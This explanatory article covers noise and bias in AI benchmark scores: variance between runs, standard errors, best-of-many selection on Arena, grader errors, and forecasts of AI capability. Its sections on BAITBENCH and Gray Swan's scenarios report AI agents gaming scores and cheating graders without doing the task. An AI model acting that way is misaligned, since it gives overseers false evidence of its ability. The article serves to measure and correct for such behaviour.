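Two runs of the same model can give different scores even when the scaffold, prompt and budget stay the same. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three coding models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, running each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The gap remained at temperature 0 because rounding and the way servers group requests still vary, and one different token early in a run can lead the agent to a different solution. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports that 11.5% of web development tasks changed between pass and fail across two runs of one model at temperature 0.

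The gap between the best and worst runs exaggerates the error in a typical run. The standard deviation between runs was mostly between 1 and 2 points. If it is 1.5 points, a second run of an unchanged agent will beat the first by 3 points or more about 8% of the time.

### The standard error of a score

The choice of questions adds its own element of chance. A different set of equally good questions would produce a different score, even for a model that always gives the same answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. If the model answers each of $n$ questions once and gets a share $p$ right, the standard error is

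$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The true score lies within about two standard errors of the measured one 95% of the time. For a model that gets 70% right:

| Questions | Standard error (points) | 95% interval | Gap needed between two separately tested models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.4 | 54% to 86% | 23 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 66% to 74% | 6 |

The formula is unreliable on small tests. If a model gets all 30 questions right, the standard error is zero, which would mean that its true accuracy is certainly 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend the Wilson interval instead, which in this case runs from 89% to 100%. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

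The formula also understates the standard error when questions are related. The mathematics benchmark MGSM has 250 problems in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in one language will often fail it in others. Miller got a standard error of 0.86 points by treating all 2,500 questions as independent, and 1.62 by grouping the translations of each problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The correct standard errors would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported.

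### Comparing models question by question

Two models that answer the same questions share some of the luck. If the set happens to be hard, both scores drop and the difference between them changes little. A paired comparison uses this by comparing the models on each question:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results on individual questions. The more the models tend to do well and badly on the same questions, the smaller the error.

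Suppose an old model solves 350 of 500 questions and a new one solves 370, a gain of 4 percentage points. Calculated from the totals alone, the standard error of the gain is 2.8 points, so the gain could easily be luck. But suppose the new model solved 45 questions that the old one missed, and the old one solved 25 that the new one missed. The models had the same result on the other 430, and comparing them question by question lowers the standard error to 1.7 points. The gain is then 2.4 times its standard error, which chance would rarely produce.

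Most pairs of models disagree more often than that. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs and found that the paired standard error is usually about the same as a single score's, which is 2 points in this example. By that rule, an evaluator would need about 1,800 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain.

Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the error further by removing noise in the answers, but it doesn't remove the noise from the choice of questions. For models near 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang estimates that a lead must be 11 points to be significant when the evaluator compares totals, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. In one comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, the paired lead was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per question, so an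 evaluator might have dismissed a real improvement as noise. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of a model) raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

### Reporting the best of many

Selection can favor the newer model, though chance alone doesn't. The best of many prompts, checkpoints or runs will usually score above its true level. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, Claude Opus and a Qwen model both scored 0.80 in their best of three runs, but Qwen couldn't repeat that result.

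Suppose $N$ versions all have the same true score $\mu$ and independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best measured score is then on average about

$$E[\max] \approx \mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

This approximation is too high when $N$ is small. It multiplies $\sigma$ by 2.15 for ten versions and 2.80 for fifty, but the correct multipliers are 1.54 and 2.25. If ten checkpoints each have a true score of 70% and a standard error of 1.5 points, the best will score about 72.3% on average, and the 2.3-point gain comes entirely from selection.

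Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so selecting the best of them inflates the top score less than selecting from the same number of independent models. Yang and Chen (2026) calculate in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 related versions require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the related versions are.

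Selection can also find a version that really is better. If the versions' true scores vary with standard deviation $\tau$, the part of the winner's lead over the average version that should remain in a new test is

$$r = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With $\tau = 1$ and $\sigma = 1.5$, the highest-scoring of ten versions scores about 2.8 points above the average. About 0.9 of those points are real and 1.9 are luck, so the carry-over ratio is 0.31.

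Yang and Chen also checked 394 leads between neighboring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be statistically significant, even without correcting for selection. Moving up one place on such a list is therefore almost no evidence of progress. The result doesn't cast doubt on larger leads, because neighbors on a list of 395 models are bound to be close.

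### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by users' votes. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes, excluding ties.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from 2 million of these contests. It found that some companies had tested many versions privately and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions privately on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. Google tested 10, and academic laboratories tested none.

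The researchers simulated the advantage this gives and reported about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. They also submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

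Arena replied that the simulation's result depends on a spread of scores the researchers chose arbitrarily. In Arena's own simulation, choosing the best of 50 identical versions added about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage then faded as new votes came in. Arena also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, and said that its policy, public since March 2024, lets any company test versions privately. If a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, Arena planned to label its score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes.

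Much of the disagreement about luck comes from the number of votes. The two identical copies had margins of error of about ±21 points, which means a standard error of about 11. At that error, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 21 points too high on average. More votes reduce the error, so the operators' figure of 11 points from luck is plausible, but 100 points from luck alone is not. Singh and colleagues' simulation also gave the versions different true scores. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that finding the best version is part of a benchmark's job.

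New votes remove the luck but not the advantage of choosing the version that Arena's voters like best. That advantage may not extend to other tests. Similarly, when Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mix containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits elsewhere. Arena's operators object that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as judge, so the result doesn't carry over directly to Arena.

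For a forecaster, the change in the amount of selection matters most. If a company picks the best of 27 versions every year and the errors stay the same size, selection inflates each year's score equally and doesn't affect the gain. If the company tested one version last year and 27 this year, the full inflation appears as progress, but only once.

### Repeated use of one test set

A developer can gradually fit a model to a test without comparing many finished models. Each time the developer keeps a change because the score went up, part of the increase tends to be luck. Suppose a developer tries 40 useless changes, each of which moves the score up or down at random with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Keeping a change only when the score rises adds about 0.2 points per attempt on average. If the effects add up, the score will be about 8 points higher after 40 attempts, with no gain on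 new questions.

Real development is less wasteful, because some changes help and their effects carry over. Recht and colleagues found that most of the gains from almost ten years of tuning on the same ImageNet images held on new ones. The risk of selecting changes that only scored well by chance is greater on small tests, because chance moves their scores further. AI agents may also increase this risk by trying changes much faster than people do.

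*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on data-prediction tasks in which a shortcut could raise the score on a visible test but not on a hidden one. On average, two AI judges found that the agents had gamed the score in 57.1% of runs. The median drop in accuracy from the visible to the hidden test was 25 points in these runs and 0.5 points in the others. This difference shows how large the false gains were, but it doesn't independently confirm the verdicts, because the judges had seen the hidden scores. Adding a rule against such shortcuts lowered the rate of gaming by only about 6 points.

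### Graders that make mistakes

An automatic grader can reject right answers or accept wrong ones, as the audits of SWE-bench Verified found. If a model truly solves a share $p$ of the tasks, the grader rejects a share $a$ of its correct solutions and accepts a share $b$ of its wrong ones, the reported score is

$$S = p(1-a) + (1-p)b$$

If a grader rejects 10% of correct solutions and accepts 20% of wrong ones, a model that truly solves 60% of the tasks scores 62%, and one that solves 70% scores 69%. Constant errors of this kind shrink a real gain of 10 points to a measured gain of 7.

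Scores can rise without any improvement in the models when grading errors change. If a new model still solves 60% of the tasks but the grader accepts twice as many of its wrong solutions, its score rises from 62% to 70%. Repairing the grader so that it stops rejecting correct solutions would raise the old model's score from 62% to 68%. Evaluators therefore need to grade both models again after any repair.

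### Counting cheating runs as failures

Some agents satisfy the grader without doing the task. The security company Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios to measure how often this happens. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and each model attempts every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed rates for 20 models, including 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

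These rates apply to Gray Swan's own scenarios, so nobody can simply subtract them from another benchmark's score. An evaluator has to look for cheating in the runs behind that score. If a share $c$ of all runs involved cheating and the grader passed a share $q$ of those, counting them as failures gives

$$S_{\text{corrected}} = S - cq$$

For a score of 70% with cheating in 8% of runs, the corrected score is 62% if the grader passed all of the cheating runs, and 70% if it passed none. Invented numbers for two pairs of models show how much the correction can matter:

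| | Reported score (%) | Runs that cheated and passed (%) | Corrected score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model A | 60 | 1 | 59 |
| New model A | 70 | 8 | 62 |
| Old model B | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| New model B | 62 | 1 | 61 |

Model A's gain falls from 10 points to 3, while model B's grows from 2 to 21. A developer that trains its model not to cheat can therefore make large progress that hardly raises the reported score.

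The corrected score can still be wrong. AISI regards the cheating rates from its automatic monitor as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases, which leaves the score too high. Counting every cheating run as a failure can also make the score too low, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Closing the loophole and rerunning the tasks would show which ones it can solve.

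### Audit trails and fuller reports

Outsiders can make few of these corrections from a single published number. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail. It would explain how people checked the tasks and what they removed, list any requirements that the tests assume but the task descriptions omit, describe the checks for leaked answers, and state the remaining uncertainty. It would also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

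OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro lacks such a trail. The company didn't publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't use the audit to recalculate earlier scores. Ganhotra wants companies to meet the same standard for their internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on one of these without describing how it built the benchmark.

Readers also need the full test setup for every model in a comparison. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) found that companies often test their own new model and copy competitors' scores from elsewhere. Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% on AutomationBench in Anthropic's tables and 50.3% in Meta's. On DeepSWE, new models from Meta, OpenAI and Google had launch scores of 75.4%, 74.1% and 73.7%. On a benchmark this small, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the order of the three would be uncertain even with identical setups.

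Miller recommends reporting the number of questions, the standard error, and the paired difference between models with its own confidence interval. Bjarnason and colleagues add that evaluators of agents should run each task several times and choose the number of runs based on the size of the gain they want to detect. Publishing the result for every question would let outsiders calculate the paired difference themselves, and software such as *evalci* (2026) automates the calculation.

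Selection is harder to document because a leaderboard has no record of the versions that a company tests on its own computers. For the versions tested on Arena, Singh and colleagues want it to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden versions a company could have tried before its lead lost statistical support, under a stated assumption about how similar the versions are. One lead on the Open LLM Leaderboard loses its support if the company tried three versions, while a lead of 3.01 standard errors on a later edition keeps its support under every correction they show. The company can remove the doubt more directly by testing its chosen version on new questions, as with a tuned prompt.

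## General ability across benchmarks and forecasts of later scores

Suppose a new model gains ten points on a coding benchmark. If it also does better at mathematics, science and general knowledge, part of the gain probably comes from greater general ability. If its other scores haven't improved, the gain is more likely specific to coding or to that one benchmark. Researchers make this reasoning precise by fitting one formula to the scores of many models on many benchmarks.

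### Ability, difficulty and slope

The formula comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who answered different questions. For a single question, a common version gives the probability of a correct answer as

$$P_{mi} = c_i + (1-c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ the question's difficulty and $a_i$ its slope, which sets how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The floor $c_i$ is the chance of guessing right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) sets it to $1/k$ for a question with $k$ options and to zero for an open question. The paper then estimates ability only from questions that at least one of the three strongest models gets wrong, because questions that all three get right don't distinguish between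 them.

Many benchmarks publish only total scores, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies the idea to whole benchmarks:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A steep slope means the benchmark's tasks are similar in difficulty, so scores climb quickly once models reach that level.

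The researchers fitted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be placed on the same scale even if they share no benchmarks, as long as scores from other models link those benchmarks. The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because they were too hard to place.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, Winogrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

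### Reading the residual

The residual $e$ is a model's actual score minus the score that the formula predicts. With it, the gain from an old model (0) to a new one (1) splits into two parts:

$$\Delta = \big[\sigma(\alpha_b(C_1 - D_b)) - \sigma(\alpha_b(C_0 - D_b))\big] + (e_1 - e_0)$$

The term in square brackets is the gain predicted from the increase in general ability, and the rest is specific to the benchmark. For example, an invented benchmark has a difficulty of 1.5 and a slope of 2. The old model has an ability of 2.0, so its predicted score is 73%, which matches its actual score. The new model has an ability of 2.3, so its predicted score is 83%, but it scores 90%. Of the 17-point gain, 10 points come from general ability and 7 are specific to the benchmark.

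Those 7 points may still be ordinary scatter. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses a similar formula to build a price index for AI services, reports a residual standard deviation of 0.449 logits, or about 11 points for a model with a predicted score of 50%. The new model's residual is 0.6 logits, and the difference between two independent residuals has a standard deviation of 0.63 logits, so an excess of this size is unremarkable. The method can therefore detect only large excesses on a single benchmark.

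A forecaster should also estimate ability without using the benchmark being predicted. Otherwise an inflated score on that benchmark raises the ability estimate and therefore the prediction, which hides part of the inflation.

Even a large residual has more than one possible cause. Zhang and colleagues, whose AIME regression found no clear jump, describe an extreme case in which a fine-tuned version of the small model Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH and 48% on the hardest MATH problems. The next-best models built on the same base scored 36% and 8%. The researchers didn't investigate the cause, but they note that other developers usually reproduce a technique that works broadly, so an isolated spike may come from overfitting or a leak.

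Residuals that follow a pattern across benchmarks are better evidence of a real skill. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than the formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Greg Burnham analyzed nearly the same data and found a second common factor after general ability, a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that he called "Claudiness". A leak from one benchmark would not produce such a pattern, though training on many kinds of coding test might. This residual is useful for choosing a programming model, but not for predicting a model's score on a biology test.

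Averages can also discard information that users care about. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) ranked more than 4,000 open models by their average score on five benchmarks. Among models with at least 70 billion parameters, this ranking agreed with a ranking by helpfulness on 54% of pairs (chance is 50%). Agreement rose to 78% when the researchers weighted each question, using weights learned from smaller models. An automatic judge produced the helpfulness ranking, and with a different judge the figures were 48% and 62%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

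### Observational scaling laws

This way of forecasting grew out of *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). An ordinary scaling law describes how performance improves with training compute within one family of models, and fitting one requires training several models of different sizes. Ruan and colleagues instead used 77 base models, from 21 families, that others had already released. They collected the models' scores on eight common benchmarks and looked for the weighted combinations that accounted for the most variation. The first combination, roughly an average of all eight scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. They interpreted the second as reasoning and the third as programming.

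Their forecasts rest on two relationships:

$$S_m \approx k_f \log F_m + n_f, \qquad \text{logit}(Y_m) \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

$S_m$ holds the three combined scores of model $m$, $F_m$ is its training compute, and $Y_m$ is its accuracy on the benchmark being forecast. The constants $k_f$ and $n_f$ differ between families because some families get more ability out of the same compute. All families share $\beta$ and $\alpha$. A forecaster can therefore use the second relationship even for a model like GPT-4, whose training compute is secret.

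The researchers fitted the relationships to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. The relationships predicted several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models, much more accurately than training compute alone did. In May 2024, the researchers registered predictions for models that didn't exist yet. By September, 20 such models were available to check, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions held up. The researchers also used weaker models' results to predict how well GPT-4 and Claude 2 would do as agents, but this test set was very small because it contained only the top 10% of models on each agent benchmark.

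Ruan and colleagues also predicted how much chain-of-thought prompting would help stronger models. Using only weak models, they fitted one curve to GSM8K scores without chain of thought and another to scores with it. Both curves accurately predicted the scores of stronger models, so the gap between them showed how much the technique would add at each level of ability. The benefit of chain of thought grew with model ability, much more than the benefit of taking the most common of several answers. However, these were all base models, so the curves could not account for developers later training models to reason without the prompt, which removed most of the prompt's benefit.

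### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI. An ECI score has no meaning outside this scale, whereas METR's time horizon is a length of human working time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the ECI's lack of a real-world unit as a tradeoff of combining many benchmarks.

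The formula fits existing scores fairly well. On average, it explains 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. But the researchers fitted the formula to these same scores, so predicting a separate measurement is a better test. They used about 60% of the models with published METR time horizons to fit a line between ability and the logarithm of the horizon, then predicted the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation. When they used scores from a single benchmark instead of ability, the median was 62% across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified did worse than predicting the average for every model, although METR's tasks also involve a lot of software work.

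This is good evidence that general ability carries over to long tasks better than a gain on a typical single benchmark does. The researchers split the models at random rather than by date, so it isn't quite a forecast. *Messier* (2026) adds some support. It fits a simpler formula, with the same slope for every task, to a different mix of agent benchmarks, and its ranking of 74 models closely matches the ECI's.

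Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 and notes that time horizons also began to grow faster that year. The time horizon evidence matters because the method used to detect accelerations in ECI scores can find ones that aren't there. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested the method on simulated data with steady progress, and the method wrongly detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average.

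Part of the faster rise may be limited to the kinds of tasks that developers train for. Epoch AI found no sign of the acceleration in one of the four measures it checked, an index based on WeirdML V2. In that benchmark, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, the faster trend is more likely to continue on tasks that resemble those used in training than on unfamiliar ones.

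The trend also combines companies that sped up at different times. A 2026 blog entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, while Anthropic's best scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, possibly because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. A forecaster who saw only the industry's best scores could mistake this for a series of accelerations and expect another. The data for each company are sparse, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

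### Scales for what a question demands

ECI scores depend on which models and benchmarks are in the data. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by describing the questions themselves. They wrote 18 rating scales, each from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A language model then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale.

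Each of 15 models received a level on every scale, based on its answers. If a question needs level 4 in logical reasoning and a model is at level 2, the model will probably fail, regardless of its knowledge. Predictions from these ratings were more accurate than those from two less transparent methods, one of which used a language model fine-tuned to make the predictions. The advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks that were not in the predictor's training data.

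The profiles also show differences between abilities that a single score would not. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, while training to reason at length improved logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, the understanding of other people's minds. A reasoning model's gain on a logic benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of its gain on a test of facts. The scale for unusual questions is also relevant to contamination, because a model that does well only on common questions may be relying on memory.

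### The best score for a given amount of compute

Forecasters often want to know what developers could achieve with a certain budget. Zhang and colleagues estimated this for six benchmarks by fitting the curve

$$q(z) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + \beta z)$$

where $z$ is the base-10 logarithm of the pretraining compute, $y_0$ the score at very low compute and $y_0 + L$ the ceiling. They wanted 98% of models with a given amount of compute to score below the curve, so they minimized a smoothed version of this penalty:

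$$\rho(r) = \max(0.98\,r,\; -0.02\,r)$$

Here $r$ is a model's score minus the height of the curve. A model one point above the curve adds 49 times as much to the total as a model one point below it, which pushes the curve toward the top of the data. Outliers such as the Benchmaxx model would determine the shape of a simpler curve through the highest scores, which would also rise whenever more people submitted models. At $10^{24}$ operations of compute, the estimated limit was 42% on GPQA, 54% on the hardest MATH problems and 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

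The researchers sorted the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard into four consecutive periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the curve on one period and tested it on the next, three times in all. The coverage error is the share of later models that fell below the curve, minus the intended 98%. It stayed within 2 percentage points on BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR. On MATH, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many later models beat the curve, mainly in the first comparison.

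A two-point error is larger than it sounds, because an error of −2 points means that 4% of models beat the curve, twice the intended 2%. The error cannot exceed +2 points, since no more than 100% of models can fall below the curve. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

A second test is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues evaluated another 2,400 models, some from new families, that were released between April 2024 and March 2026 and had never been on the leaderboard. The old curves still lay above the best scores, with the main exceptions again on MATH. On the other benchmarks, newer techniques had done little to raise the best score open models could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. Growing contamination or practice would have pushed scores above the curves, so neither can have added much to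 the best scores during this time. This test could not detect inflation already present when the researchers fitted the curves.

In a related fit for models with 13 billion parameters, the limit on MATH rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while the limit on MMLU-Pro rose from 15% to 52%. The MMLU-Pro rise is consistent with that benchmark's stable curve, because later models of the same size often trained on more text and so used more compute.

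Most of the improvement on MATH probably came after pretraining. Base models were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval. Better reasoning is one likely cause, and leaked questions may be another. Many of the later models build on Qwen2.5, and Wu and colleagues found signs that one Qwen2.5 model had memorized MATH-500, which comes from the same collection of problems. The curves can't show how much better reasoning and leaked questions each contributed.

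Zhang and colleagues also looked for common factors in the scores. The first three accounted for about 95% of the variation. The first rose clearly with compute, while the other two stayed almost flat. This agrees with the single dominant factor researchers found when they gave all models equal practice. More pretraining compute seems to raise general ability, while a model's particular strengths depend on choices such as its data and later training. A forecast based on planned spending should therefore be more reliable for an average over many benchmarks than for any one of them.

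### Inflation shared by all benchmarks

The first factor is not necessarily pure ability. Suppose a model's developer has practiced every common test format, and this helps on all benchmarks as much as an extra amount of ability $u_m$ would. The formula becomes

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m + u_m - D_b)\big)$$

Only the sum $C_m + u_m$ affects the scores, so no number of benchmarks can separate the two. A model inflated this way would have a higher estimated ability and no suspicious residuals. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that this can happen when they traced newer models' lead on MMLU and GSM8K almost entirely to practice. As with any shared bias, the trend is misleading only if $u_m$ grows from one generation to the next.

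Inference budgets can affect the ECI in the same way. *Frontier Lag* notes that the index uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings, such as different levels of thinking effort. A developer can therefore raise its model's estimated ability by offering a more expensive setting. Customers who pay for that setting do get the gain, but a forecaster who attributes it to the model and then adds a separate gain for larger budgets would count it twice.

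### Separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation

One way to avoid such double counting is to make a separate forecast for each level of elicitation. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this for three agent benchmarks in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They first compared six methods on 38 models, fitting on earlier models and predicting later ones. Predicting benchmark scores directly from release date gave a typical error of 12.5 points. Predicting general ability from release date, and then the score from general ability, reduced the error to 8.2 points. Using Chatbot Arena ratings in place of general ability gave an error of 9.5 points. Splitting the forecast helps because the second step can use data from all models, while only the few record-setting models show how fast the frontier is moving.

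The real forecasts used the Arena method because nearly all leading models had an Arena rating. The low-elicitation forecast used one simple scaffold, limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens, for SWE-bench Verified and the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. The high-elicitation forecast added the best published results. RE-Bench, which tests research engineering, had only one set of scores, from METR.

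| Benchmark | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (human expert = 1) | 0.73 | no forecast |

The gap on SWE-bench Verified is much larger than on Cybench, probably because more people had built specialized scaffolds for SWE-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench tasks with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one, a difference of 1.2 logits. The forecasts for January 2026 are further apart, at 1.7 logits, so the high forecast assumes that scaffolds will keep improving along with the models, while the low forecast keeps the scaffold fixed.

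The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified overshot by at least 6 points. The best published score was 80.9% when OpenAI explained in 2026 why it had stopped reporting the benchmark, so the best score in January can't have been higher. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because their method didn't account for models that use more compute on each answer.

But the miss doesn't show that models improved more slowly than expected, because the forecast assumed that a perfect agent would score 100%, while OpenAI's later audit suggests a limit of about 84%. Under that limit, the same method could not have predicted 87%. Developers' own results can't be used to test the low forecast, since they come from much stronger setups than a 50-message scaffold. Testing it would require running models from January 2026 with the original scaffold.

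### How other forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts, by contrast, have mostly been too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of predictions about AI and found that nearly all were underestimates. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) were furthest off. AI experts came closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected a top score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

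Faulty questions could explain part of that miss. If the 32% referred to the first version of FrontierMath, where errors limited the attainable score to about 57%, it amounts to 56% of what was possible, which is still far below 94%. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of the year, but Todd estimates that the companies passed that figure by July. Too little faith in benchmarks was therefore not the only cause of the error.

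Forecasts of time horizons were also too low. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, later data put the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, or roughly 10-fold growth a year. Over two years, horizons would grow 11-fold at the first rate and about 100-fold at the second. METR noted in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024, but the evidence at the time came from only six models.

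Predictions of general ability seem to have had smaller errors. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extended the trend from September 2024 and found that it would have slightly underestimated ability over the next year. The paper chose that date as a hard case because reasoning models were just arriving, and all the models that set new records afterward were reasoning models.

A small error in estimating ability can produce a very large error in the predicted score on one benchmark. If a benchmark has a slope of 4, a forecaster who underestimates ability by 0.5 units on that paper's scale might predict a score of 32% when the actual score is 78%. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so the forecast is off by 46 points but only about 11 months. It is therefore fairer to judge forecasts by their error in months than in points.

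Todd's count is also weaker evidence of a lasting bias than you would expect from so many forecasts. They all covered the same 18 months, so one unexpectedly fast stretch would make most of them too low. The count is a reason to allow for progress faster than the trend, but it doesn't show that the next forecasts will be too low by the same amount.

### Pretraining loss as an outside check

Developers have another measure of progress that needs no public questions, prompts or scaffolds. They can give a base model text that it hasn't seen and measure how well it predicts each token. The loss, or log-perplexity, is

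$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better. In Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist published this figure for the company's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should use it to compare their progress.

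Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss was measured on text from OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Across 13 models, it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Equivalently, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token grew at a rate of 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

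Leaked benchmark questions, practice with multiple-choice formats, or a better scaffold can't explain this result, so it is strong evidence that OpenAI's base models really improved. It is weaker evidence about how general the improvement is, because all the test text is code from one company. A developer that trained on more code of a similar kind would probably lower the loss on this text without making the model better at history or medicine.

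The new rate may not last, either. In a comment in *gw's Shortform* (2026), the user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. On this account, the steep fall reflects a backlog of research, so the improvement would remain, but a forecaster who extended the line would overestimate later progress. With 13 models over about four years, the data after the break provide little evidence about which account is right.

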